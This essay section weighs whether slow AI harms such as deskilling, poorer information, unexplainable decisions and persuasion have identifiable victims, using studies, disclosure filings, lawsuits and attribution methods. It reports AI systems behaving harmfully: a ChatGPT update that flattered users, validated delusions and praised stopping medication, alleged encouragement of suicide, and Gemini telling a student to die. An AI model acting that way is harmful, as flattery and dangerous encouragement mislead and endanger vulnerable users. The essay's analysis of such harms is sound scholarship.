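The second premise of the argument from victims is that slow damage to knowledge and institutions has no identifiable victims like the student with a lowered grade or the sub-postmaster with a false shortfall. Four proposed harms can test this premise: skilled people lose abilities that they hand over to AI, the public's shared information gets worse, officials can no longer check or explain their decisions, and AI persuades people or narrows the range of their opinions. These harms differ in how strong the evidence for them is and in how hard it is to name a victim.

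### Doctors who lose a skill

The best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

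Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A trial at these centres switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%).

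Per 1,000 patients, the number with a growth found fell from 284 to 224, a drop of 60 (95% confidence interval 16 to 105).

Suppose the AI caused the whole fall and both groups of patients had equally many growths. Of every 1,000 patients whom the doctors examined after the change, 776 went home with no growth found. About 60 of them had one that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. The chance that any particular patient in the 776 is one of the 60 is

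60/776 ≈ 7.7%

or about one in 13. These patients have no reason to suspect anything, because their result looks like good news.

Even a patient who later learned that the doctor had missed a growth would have trouble proving that AI was to blame, since doctors missed some growths before they started using it. If 400 of the 1,000 patients had a growth (an invented figure), the doctors would have missed 116 before the change and 176 after it, or 60 more. The probability that the loss of skill caused a particular miss after the change would be 60/176, or 34%. An ordinary English or American civil claim requires more than 50%. The probability would exceed 50% if fewer than 344 patients had a growth, but nobody knows the true number, so no patient can show that theirs was one of the 60 additional misses.

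These are statistical victims of a fairly concentrated harm. Most adenomas never become cancer, so most of the 60 will lose nothing, but one or two might develop a cancer that the doctor could have prevented. For the group as a whole, the harm is easy to trace to a system because the four centres used one product and recorded when they installed it.

However, the fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Including those done with AI, examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different patients. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but could not adjust for everything. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest,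 which may partly be because unusually high figures tend to drift back towards the average. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (eight, up from six), although these numbers are small. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers it important that the study lacks data on inspection time, which could significantly affect how much doctors find.

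A newer Norwegian trial is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors did not get significantly worse either. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Such a recovery would not help patients much in a hospital that keeps its AI and has to work without it during a breakdown.

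*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study. That study was possible only because endoscopists already counted the adenomas they found and the AI was repeatedly turned off during the trial. Few other jobs have a comparable record of what people can do unaided.

### A poorer supply of information

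In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. AI companies have released much better models since then. The journalists also did not compare the answers with what people would otherwise have read, so the study does not show that the assistants left anyone worse informed.

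AI can also reduce the supply of information by taking readers away from those who produce it. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that Americans clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches with an AI summary and in 15% of those without one. Some of this gap may arise because Google shows summaries for questions that need little further reading.

Publishers are identifiable victims of this loss because they can count their missing visitors, but their readers' losses are harder to see. If a local paper has to lay off a reporter, residents lose articles they will never know about, and on most days this barely affects any one of them. They also could not easily trace the loss to one AI system, because several companies offer similar tools and newspapers were losing advertising to the internet long before chatbots existed.

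*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) reviewed 86 papers and concluded that systemic risks from AI rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. One of its examples is fake online content that lowers general trust "without directly harming any one person". The review recorded what scholars had written without judging how plausible it was, so it is evidence that this view is common but not that the harm occurs.

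### Officials who cannot check or explain a decision

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the broadest case that AI damages institutions. They argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another. An official who lets AI assess applications gets less practice in assessing them. Automation also removes chances for a colleague to object or a manager to reconsider. Responsibility can disappear into "ethics sinks", a term Hartzog and Silbey borrow from Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson for arrangements in which no person is accountable for what a bureaucracy does.

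On this account, the damage comes from AI that works as its designers intended, so there is no fault to report. Hartzog and Silbey add that the features responsible are often invisible to users, which makes them hard to resist. Their argument comes from the sociology of institutions, and they do not measure how much expertise any agency has lost.

The best recent evidence is a few separate incidents. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to draft court orders containing serious errors. The judges had withdrawn the orders after lawyers in the cases noticed the errors. The same month, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on automated welfare penalties. Deloitte had used AI on the report, and an academic had noticed that it cited works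 that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court ruling on Robodebt. In all these cases officials accepted work they had not checked, but that also happened before AI, and a few incidents are not enough to show that officials are becoming less able to check.

The losers here are often easy to identify. Somebody who is refused a benefit or a permit has a letter with their name on it, may have lost a great deal, and knows which agency to blame. The second premise is false for these people. But they may still be unable to tell whether the decision was a mistake. England's students could compare the model's grade with their teacher's, but an applicant has no such comparison if no official can explain the case. An appeal would not help much if the officials hearing it relied on the same system. As the damage gets worse, the victims remain identifiable but find it harder to recognise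 that they are victims.

Applicants who receive the right decision also lose something if nobody in government understands the rules well enough to change them. They share that loss with everyone else and would have little reason to complain.

Critics think Hartzog and Silbey judge AI against an idealised picture of institutions. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, responds to the claim that AI destroys institutions by asking "compared to" what. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect AI advice and none, so a competent human lawyer is the wrong comparison. Paul Horwitz, who discusses both articles in a 2026 review for Jotwell, thinks this objection somewhat misses the point, but he adds that institutions were weakening before AI arrived. In 2020, for example, the *New York Times* gave in to a staff revolt against its opinion editor, which Horwitz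 sees as a collapse of the roles that hold a newspaper together. He compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house that is already burning. If he is right, it would be hard to tell how much of the damage AI caused.

### Persuasion and narrower opinion

Experiments provide good evidence that AI can change people's minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. The models shifted opinions, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the participants had volunteered for a study, and most voters do not spend ten minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Nobody has measured how far AI has moved public opinion outside such experiments.

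An older Facebook experiment gives a better idea of what a victim would look like. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, researchers varied whether 61 million users saw a reminder to vote and whether it included pictures of friends who had voted. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) estimated that the reminders produced about 340,000 extra votes, or one for every 180 people in the experiment. Extra votes are not a harm, but a message could keep people from voting in the same way. None of those 340,000 people could know that they would not have voted without the reminders, and only Facebook had the data to detect the effect.

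An individual voter loses very little from such manipulation, but a candidate who narrowly loses an election loses a great deal and can usually contest the result. The candidate would have to prove that the manipulation changed enough votes to alter the outcome, which might be impossible without the company's records. Even so, the second premise leaves out this kind of victim, who has good reason to look for a cause.

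The victims are less obvious when AI narrows the range of topics that scientists study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by nearly 5%. More successful scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused all of their advantage. But if AI caused both the advantage and the narrowing, every scientist who used it had a reason to continue. Smuha calls this the egocentrism problem. The people who lost were those who would have benefited from the research that nobody did, and there is no way to identify them.

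*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues that European law overlooks this kind of influence. It distinguishes informational risks, such as the spread of misleading content, from cognitive risks to how people interpret information and behavioural risks to how they choose. A company can cause all three through design decisions that are each lawful and do serious damage only when repeated, so regulators looking for a defective product or a violated right would find neither. Kommerskollegium also worries that language models will give people contested or uncertain knowledge as if it were settled.

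The agency defines these risks as ones that do not depend on identifiable harm to individuals, but some of its examples involve such harm. One is "SkinnyTok", a trend in which social media users who pause on a video about weight loss soon see more extreme ones. A teenager who develops an eating disorder after months of this is an identifiable victim, with a diagnosis and perhaps a viewing history as evidence. So is a shopper whom an app has steered into unaffordable instalment payments, with the bills as evidence. The agency also acknowledges that researchers disagree about how large and how harmful filter bubbles are, and that evidence on the effects on trade is limited.

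The four harms compare as follows:

| Harm | Who loses | Loss per person | Could they know? | Traceable to one system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Patients or clients | Usually nothing, occasionally severe | Hardly ever | For a group, sometimes |
| Poorer information | Readers and publishers | Small for readers, large for some publishers | Publishers could | Seldom |
| Unexplained decisions | Applicants and the public | Often large for applicants | They know the decision, but maybe not that it is wrong | Usually |
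| Persuasion and narrowing | Voters, candidates and people who miss out on neglected ideas | Tiny for most voters, large for a losing candidate | Rarely | Only with the company's data |

The second premise is therefore too strong, because only narrowing comes close to having no identifiable victims. A weaker version still holds. Most of the people harmed could not find out that they had been, and the few who could would be complaining about only part of the harm. For example, a publisher wants its lost revenue back, and a court could order that without making readers any better informed.

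### Which harms companies tell investors about

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They have to mention a harm to other people only if it might also cost the company money. In *Whose Risks Count?*, a large study of company filings, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) investigated whether companies had disclosed the kinds of harm that their AI systems later caused.

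The researchers gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Two AI models sorted the incidents and the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and a human coder who checked samples mostly agreed with the models. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident, and the researchers looked for the incident's type of risk in those filings.

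Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the method. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of harm that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of in its filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a type of harm that Alphabet did not mention in its filings before or afterwards.

For half of the 1,901 incidents, neither filing mentioned the type of risk. The filings disclosed it for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms. These are harms to the supply of information, democratic processes or the distribution of power, so they overlap heavily with the gradual harms. The filings omitted the type of risk for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and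 78% of those that harmed society.

A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by luck. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year and counted how many the company would seem to have disclosed in advance. By luck alone, companies would seem to have disclosed 54% of system failures, not far below the actual 62%, and 29% of social system harms, compared with the actual 1%. The near-absence of advance disclosure for social system harms is therefore more striking than the high rate for system failures.

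A lack of identifiable victims poorly explains why companies ignore these harms. Only 63 of the 169 social system harms fell on society as a whole. The other 106 harmed particular people, groups or organisations, yet companies left nearly all of them out of their filings as well. The Turkish news outlets could be named and could measure their losses, but this made no difference. Allmendinger and colleagues think the more likely reason is that such harms seldom cost the company anything. That fits the cases of reversal, in which it mattered whether the harm reached someone with the power to stop the system. However, the study recorded disclosures, not costs, so some of these harms may have been expensive for companies that did not disclose them.

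Harms to groups can appear in the filings. Before 2024, companies left out 85% of incidents in which AI discriminated against a group or produced toxic content about it, but since then they have left out 3%. The share of social system harms they left out fell only from 99% to 96% over the same period.

None of these figures measures reversal. A company can warn investors about a risk and keep the system, as Tesla did. Tesla had already disclosed the type of risk in 93% of its incidents, many of which involved driver assistance. Only 1% of all the incidents led a company to revise its filing to refer to the incident. A company can also withdraw a system under pressure from outside the disclosure process. Meta shut down Facebook's facial recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after an accident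 in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press rather than to disclosure. To study reversal, a researcher would have to check which systems in the 1,901 incidents are still running.

The sample also leaves out companies that made no such filings, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The databases depend on news coverage of particular events, so the slowest harms are probably missing altogether.

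### The objection that a harm without a victim is no harm

To harm is to make somebody worse off, and people can be worse off even when nobody can identify them. If AI did cause the fall in the Polish detection rate, some patients went home with a growth that doctors would otherwise have removed, and they are in as much danger as they would be if the doctors had a list of their names. A lack of identifiable victims therefore does not generally show that the fear of gradual harm is only a dislike of change.

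Harms too small to notice can also add up. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an imperceptible amount, yet by the end all the victims are in agony. Millions of slightly misleading AI answers might do similar damage to public knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because a misinformed public, unlike Parfit's victims, may not feel the total harm.

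The objection has more force against claims about opinion. Someone whose views have shifted after many conversations with an AI may be content with the new ones and think the old ones foolish. Calling that person harmed requires a standard other than their own satisfaction. For instance, they might now believe more falsehoods, or they might object if they learned how their views had changed. If neither is true, it is hard to say what they have lost.

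In a milder version of the objection, the harms are real but are ordinary social problems. Countries have coped with poor schools and declining newspapers without expecting anyone to withdraw an automated system, and Horwitz's point that institutions were already in trouble fits this view. But if gradual harms are ordinary social problems, the relevant evidence is how well governments have dealt with such problems, and the past reversals that optimists cite, such as Robodebt and the A-level grades, have little relevance. The view also depends on AI leaving people with the means to deal with these problems, which Kulveit and colleagues dispute.

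Regular measurements of whole populations could show whether people are worse off and whether AI is responsible. They would have to begin before AI is in general use, or keep a comparison group without it, and they would have to be large. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a detection rate from *p* to *q*, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. Ignoring differences between doctors, the number of examinations they need in each period is about

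*n* = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/(*p* − *q*)²

For the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, *n* is about 820, which a few busy clinics can reach in several months. For a fall of one percentage point, it is about 31,500. That smaller fall would still mean that doctors miss a growth they would previously have found in ten more patients per 1,000. A single clinic probably wouldn't notice the change, but a national registry might. Norway's Gastronet, which supplied the data for Pedersen and colleagues' trial, already collects detection rates from routine colonoscopies, and hospitals could switch their AI off on random days to record how well doctors detect growths without it.

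The other harms would need new measurements:

- **Information:** Researchers could ask a random sample of the public every year to judge whether recent factual claims are true, using whatever tools they normally use. Surveys of trust are a poor substitute, because trust also falls when people correctly notice that a source has got worse.
- **Officials' decisions:** Auditors could pick decisions at random, ask the officials responsible to explain them and have someone else decide the same cases without AI. They could also slip known errors into an AI's recommendations and count how many the officials catch.
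- **Opinion:** AI companies could withhold a feature from a random group of users and compare the accuracy and variety of the two groups' beliefs after a year. Outsiders could not run this experiment without the companies' cooperation.

Good results from such tests would be a strong reason to stop worrying about a particular harm. Bad results would show that the harm exists and roughly how many people it affects, but those people would still be statistical victims.

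## How diffuse harms come to be represented by particular people

The main objection to the second premise is that a harm can be small on average and still ruin a few people. If a chatbot slightly misleads hundreds of millions of users, some of them will be unusually young, ill or trusting, and will lose a great deal. These few have a strong reason to complain, and if they get the product changed, everyone else benefits. Olson described something similar in small groups, where the member with the most to lose does the work for the rest.

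A large number of users makes such a complaint very likely. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a product seriously injures one user in a million, and that only 1% of the injured ever go to a lawyer or a reporter. Among 500 million users there are 500 serious injuries, and the chance that at least one of these people complains is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

With 10 million users there are only 10 serious injuries, and the chance falls to about 10%. The calculation treats each person's decision as independent, but one complaint in the news tends to prompt others.

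Even when someone complains, the objection succeeds only if the severe harm and the mild one have the same cause and the remedy removes that cause instead of only protecting people like the one who complained.

### From one injury to a general demand

Someone first has to find the severe case. With chatbots, that person is often a parent who finds months of conversations on a dead child's phone. Few injured people have such a good record. In Felstiner and colleagues' example, the cancer patients living downwind of a test site had nothing in writing to connect their illness with the radiation.

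The family then has to show that the product caused the injury. The company can answer that the child was already ill or, in the case of social media, that other users posted the harmful material. Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects internet companies from liability for what third parties post. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the lawyers in the social media cases therefore blamed design features such as autoplay, which automatically starts the next video. This tactic also makes one person's case more general, because nearly all users get autoplay, while only some see a particular harmful post.

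Next, an aggregator collects similar cases. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle law firm, and the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law have done this for families suing social media and AI companies. Finally, somebody has to demand a change that would help people other than the claimants. Many cases stop here, because a company can usually pay an individual claimant to drop the matter.

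### The flattering ChatGPT update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, about as quickly as Ofqual had dropped its grading model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

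OpenAI had made several changes at once, including rewarding the model in training for the kind of reply that users gave a thumbs-up. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests before the launch did not reveal the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. A larger trial might not have helped, because people enjoy flattery and the users at risk may have been among those who gave the update a thumbs-up.

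Individual examples showed a problem that had not appeared in the averages. Users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising a deliberately terrible business idea and congratulating someone for stopping their medication. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) mentioned on his blog that several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

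Few of the people who posted screenshots were real victims, and some were only teasing the chatbot. They could still represent other users by showing the responses anyone might get. This supports a stronger form of the objection, which holds that a diffuse harm needs a good example but not a badly hurt victim.

The circumstances were unusually favourable, though. ChatGPT changed within two days, so users could compare it with the version they had used the week before, and OpenAI could still restore that version. If the chatbot had become a little more flattering every month for three years, users would have had no such comparison, and OpenAI would have had no clear version to restore.

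Besides restoring the old model, the company promised to test for flattery before future launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. These changes could protect all of ChatGPT's users, not only those who had complained. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of users as 500 million a week. But OpenAI still considered users' ratings a useful training signal, so some pressure towards pleasing answers remained.

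### The lawsuits over the same model

The older version of GPT-4o is also the subject of lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. In November the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law brought seven more cases on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was flattering and manipulative. If they are right, the April update made an existing fault worse, and withdrawing the update did not remove it.

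When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. A severely injured user who seeks a fix may therefore have to act against the wishes of the people it would supposedly benefit, which is another example of Smuha's egocentrism problem.

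Families have continued to sue. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medication that kept her alive. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

That same month, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that focus on physical danger, such as encouragement of suicide and violence or bad medical advice. The states also allege harm to critical thinking and describe the models' flattery as a way of making users dependent. These allegations could apply to very many users, few of whom could have sued over them alone. The objection fits these events well, because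 complaints about a diffuse harm have reached court alongside the severe cases.

The states' main charge, however, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and a court could agree without deciding whether ChatGPT weakens anyone's thinking. OpenAI might then have to describe the product more honestly without having to change its design.

The company's own changes have mostly concerned people like the claimants. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and later began estimating users' ages. These measures may save lives, but they do nothing for an adult whose judgement slowly worsens because a chatbot agrees with them too readily.

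### Character.AI's limits on under-18s

Character.AI, which lets people converse with invented characters, distinguished even more sharply between protected and unprotected users. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Other families also sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed.

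In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Besides the lawsuits, it faced questions from regulators and a bill that two US senators had just introduced to ban AI companions for minors. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

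Withdrawing its central feature from a whole class of users was a large concession by the company, though by its own account they were less than 10% of the total. Adults can still talk for hours to a character that never gets bored or needs anything in return. If the wider harm is that people lose the habit of dealing with one another, most of those at risk on Character.AI are adults.

Adults are entitled to make choices that others think unwise, which is a good reason to treat them differently. But it is a reason to leave the wider harm alone, so it doesn't support the objection that severe cases would lead to that harm being corrected.

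### The social media trials of 2026

More than 3,000 claims over social media addiction are in a joint proceeding in California's state courts, and more than 3,000 others are in a federal one. Judges select a few representative cases, known as bellwethers, to try first. The law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), compares this to statistical sampling, because the results should show whether the other claims are likely to succeed and what each is worth.

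The first of these trials to reach a verdict ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The claimant, K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively since childhood. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube shows that jurors found the company negligent in the "design or operation" of its service and found this negligence a "substantial factor" in harming her. Jurors also found Meta negligent and awarded her $6 million in all, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

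The money compensated one woman and punished the companies but did not require them to redesign anything. Most of the later test cases have not reached a verdict. A claimant whose trial was due in July settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap and dropped the case against Meta. On 2 November, the week their trial was due to open, two teenagers settled with Snap, after the other three companies had already settled with them.

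Gregory Dickinson, another law professor whom Bansal interviewed, thinks the companies have a decent defence, since a claimant can rarely show that a specific feature harmed her, but settle anyway for fear of an enormous verdict. The terms are confidential, so these settlements resemble the way the Australian government cancelled Robodebt debts one at a time, ending each dispute without a ruling that could help anyone else.

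State governments have obtained much more. In New Mexico, jurors imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta in March, and in August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered new safeguards for children. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he likened the psychological harm from Meta's platforms to pollution from factories. Meta said it would appeal. Later in August, it settled with more than 50 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) and *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) describe the terms.

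| Design feature, for under-18s | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the apps | At most 90 hours a month | Daily limit and a block at night |
| Counts of likes | Hidden | Hidden by default |
| Autoplay | Unchanged | Off by default |
| Personalised feed | Unchanged | Still the default, but teenagers can switch the home feed to chronological order |
| Infinite scroll | Unchanged | Unchanged |

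These product changes are real and affect millions of teenagers who did not sue, but they leave the features at the centre of the case mostly in place. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told Jackson that making the alternative feed optional was a missed opportunity, because few people change their default settings.

Biedscheid said he left autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations alone because other platforms use them too, so restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. The same reasoning would protect any harmful design that a whole industry has adopted, and gradual harms from AI are likely to come from such designs. The settlement partly deals with this problem. Meta must pay about $5 billion of the money only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations, in which case it must also tighten its limits for teenagers. Meta's *Our Agreement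 With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) urges TikTok and YouTube to accept them, on the grounds that teenagers restricted on one app move to another.

Adults get almost nothing from either outcome. For example, the recommendation systems that choose what they read about politics have not changed. This is not a failure by the people who brought the lawsuits, which were about children's mental health, but it limits how far those children can represent the public.

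### Publishers and AI summaries

Publishers could represent the public in a different way, by defending the supply of information they sell. Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in September 2025 over the AI summaries at the top of its search results. Penske alleges that Google uses its power over search to make publishers supply material for summaries that take away their readers.

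A group of independent publishers had already complained to the European Commission, with help from Foxglove, the legal group behind the threatened A-level lawsuit. The Commission opened a formal investigation that December. In January 2026 Britain's competition regulator proposed that Google let publishers keep their articles out of the summaries without losing their place in ordinary search results.

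Publishers represent the public only where their losses overlap. If Google had to pay a newspaper enough to keep its reporters, readers would still get their reporting. But the right to opt out of Google's summaries could leave readers worse off, because the summaries would still appear and would draw on the sites that stayed in, which might be less careful. Publishers also have little reason to sue over a summary that misleads readers but doesn't reduce the publishers' traffic.

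### Linking a general cause to a particular loss

In most of these cases the claimant's hardest task is to connect a widespread cause to one person's loss. Climate scientists faced a similar problem. Greenhouse gases warm the whole planet, but heatwaves happened before people emitted these gases, so for a long time scientists would say only that no single heatwave could be blamed on climate change. With event attribution, they estimate how much more likely warming made a heatwave, rather than asking whether warming caused it.

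Scientists define the event, for instance a summer above a certain temperature in a certain region. They estimate its probability in today's climate, *p*₁, from weather records and climate models. Then they run the models without human emissions to estimate what the probability would have been, *p*₀. Two figures follow:

risk ratio = *p*₁/*p*₀

attributable fraction = 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁

If such a summer now has a 4% chance each year and would have had a 1% chance without the emissions, the risk ratio is 4 and the attributable fraction is 75%. This means that, on average, three out of four such summers would not otherwise have happened. A risk ratio above 2 gives an attributable fraction above 50%, which is enough for an ordinary civil claim.

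Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen published the first well-known result of this kind in *Nature* in 2004. They found it very likely that human influence had at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as Europe's in 2003. For the extreme heat in north-western North America in June 2021, the research group World Weather Attribution estimated a risk ratio of at least 150, which puts the attributable fraction above 99%. In 2023, Multnomah County in Oregon, where dozens of people had died in that heat, sued oil companies over it.

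A claimant also has to connect the emissions to a particular company. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, feared that a glacial lake would flood his house. He asked the German energy company RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, because RWE had produced about that share of the world's industrial emissions. In May 2025 a German court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable, but rejected his claim because the risk to his own house was too small.

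The same formula works for AI. In the Polish colonoscopy example, it gives a 34% probability that lost skill caused a particular missed growth. The April 2025 ChatGPT update could have provided another test, since it began and ended on known dates. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 70 in every 100,000 users showed signs of delusion in an ordinary week, and 100 did in a week when the update was running. The attributable fraction would be 30%. Among 500 million users, this would mean 150,000 more people with such signs, although none of them could prove their case from these figures alone.

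If a chatbot wrote out a dangerous medication schedule and the user followed it, the transcript might give the family direct evidence of a kind no climate claimant could have. Event attribution would be most useful for AI harms that leave no such record.

For those harms, the main difficulty is estimating *p*₀. Scientists can use physics to simulate a world without emissions, but nobody has a comparably reliable model of a society without chatbots. Researchers would have to get *p*₀ from people who had not used the AI, preferably chosen at random. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't show the rate among comparable people without ChatGPT, or what the rate would be if ChatGPT were designed differently.

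They would also need a specific event. A heatwave can be defined as a temperature above a threshold, and a missed growth or a lost election could also count as an event, but a slow decline in the public's ability to judge evidence has no obvious event to point to. Dividing responsibility among companies would be harder too, because conversations with one chatbot may do more damage than the same number with another, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it.

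### When companies fix only the visible part

A company that protects its most vulnerable users can also reduce the pressure to fix everything else. In the earlier example, 500 serious injuries made a complaint almost certain. If the company makes such injuries a hundred times rarer without changing the mild harm to everyone, only five people are seriously injured, and the chance that any of them complains falls to

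1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

The company did good by preventing 495 serious injuries, but this also left almost no one who might force it to deal with the mild harm.

In 2025, Wei Dai made a related argument about AI safety research. Company leaders and policymakers readily understand some problems, which Wei Dai calls legible, and are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see that one of these is unsolved. Other problems are illegible because they are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy the system without noticing them. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

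Suppose researchers need eight years to solve the illegible problems. If the legible ones take ten years, leaders wait ten years and deploy a system with both kinds solved. If researchers solve the legible ones in six years, leaders deploy then, with the illegible problems still open. On these assumptions, faster progress on legible problems makes the outcome worse. Wei Dai concludes that making illegible problems legible is more valuable than solving legible ones.

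The argument implies that child-safety measures could speed up the adoption of chatbots already in use. A school is more likely to buy a chatbot that no longer endangers vulnerable pupils, and the chatbot might then weaken the reasoning of many other pupils.

Critics object that leaders deploy AI despite problems they can see. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. If leaders would deploy in year six regardless of the research, solving the legible problems by then makes the system safer without hastening deployment.

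These cases partly support both sides. OpenAI launched the flattering update when its testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong, and withdrew it within days once the problem was obvious, much as Wei Dai would expect. Infinite scroll fits the critics' view better, because it remains in use despite years of public criticism and two major legal defeats for Meta.

Another reply, which Wei Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, is that work on legible problems may teach researchers what they need to solve obscure ones. Event attribution developed in roughly this way, from heatwaves with good temperature records to harder cases such as storms and droughts. Similarly, courts hearing lawsuits over suicides could demand that AI companies hand over data, which researchers could later use to measure milder harms. The recent settlements make this less likely, since Snap's terms are secret and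 the public is unlikely to see the audits of Meta.

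## Ways of correcting harm that do not need a victim

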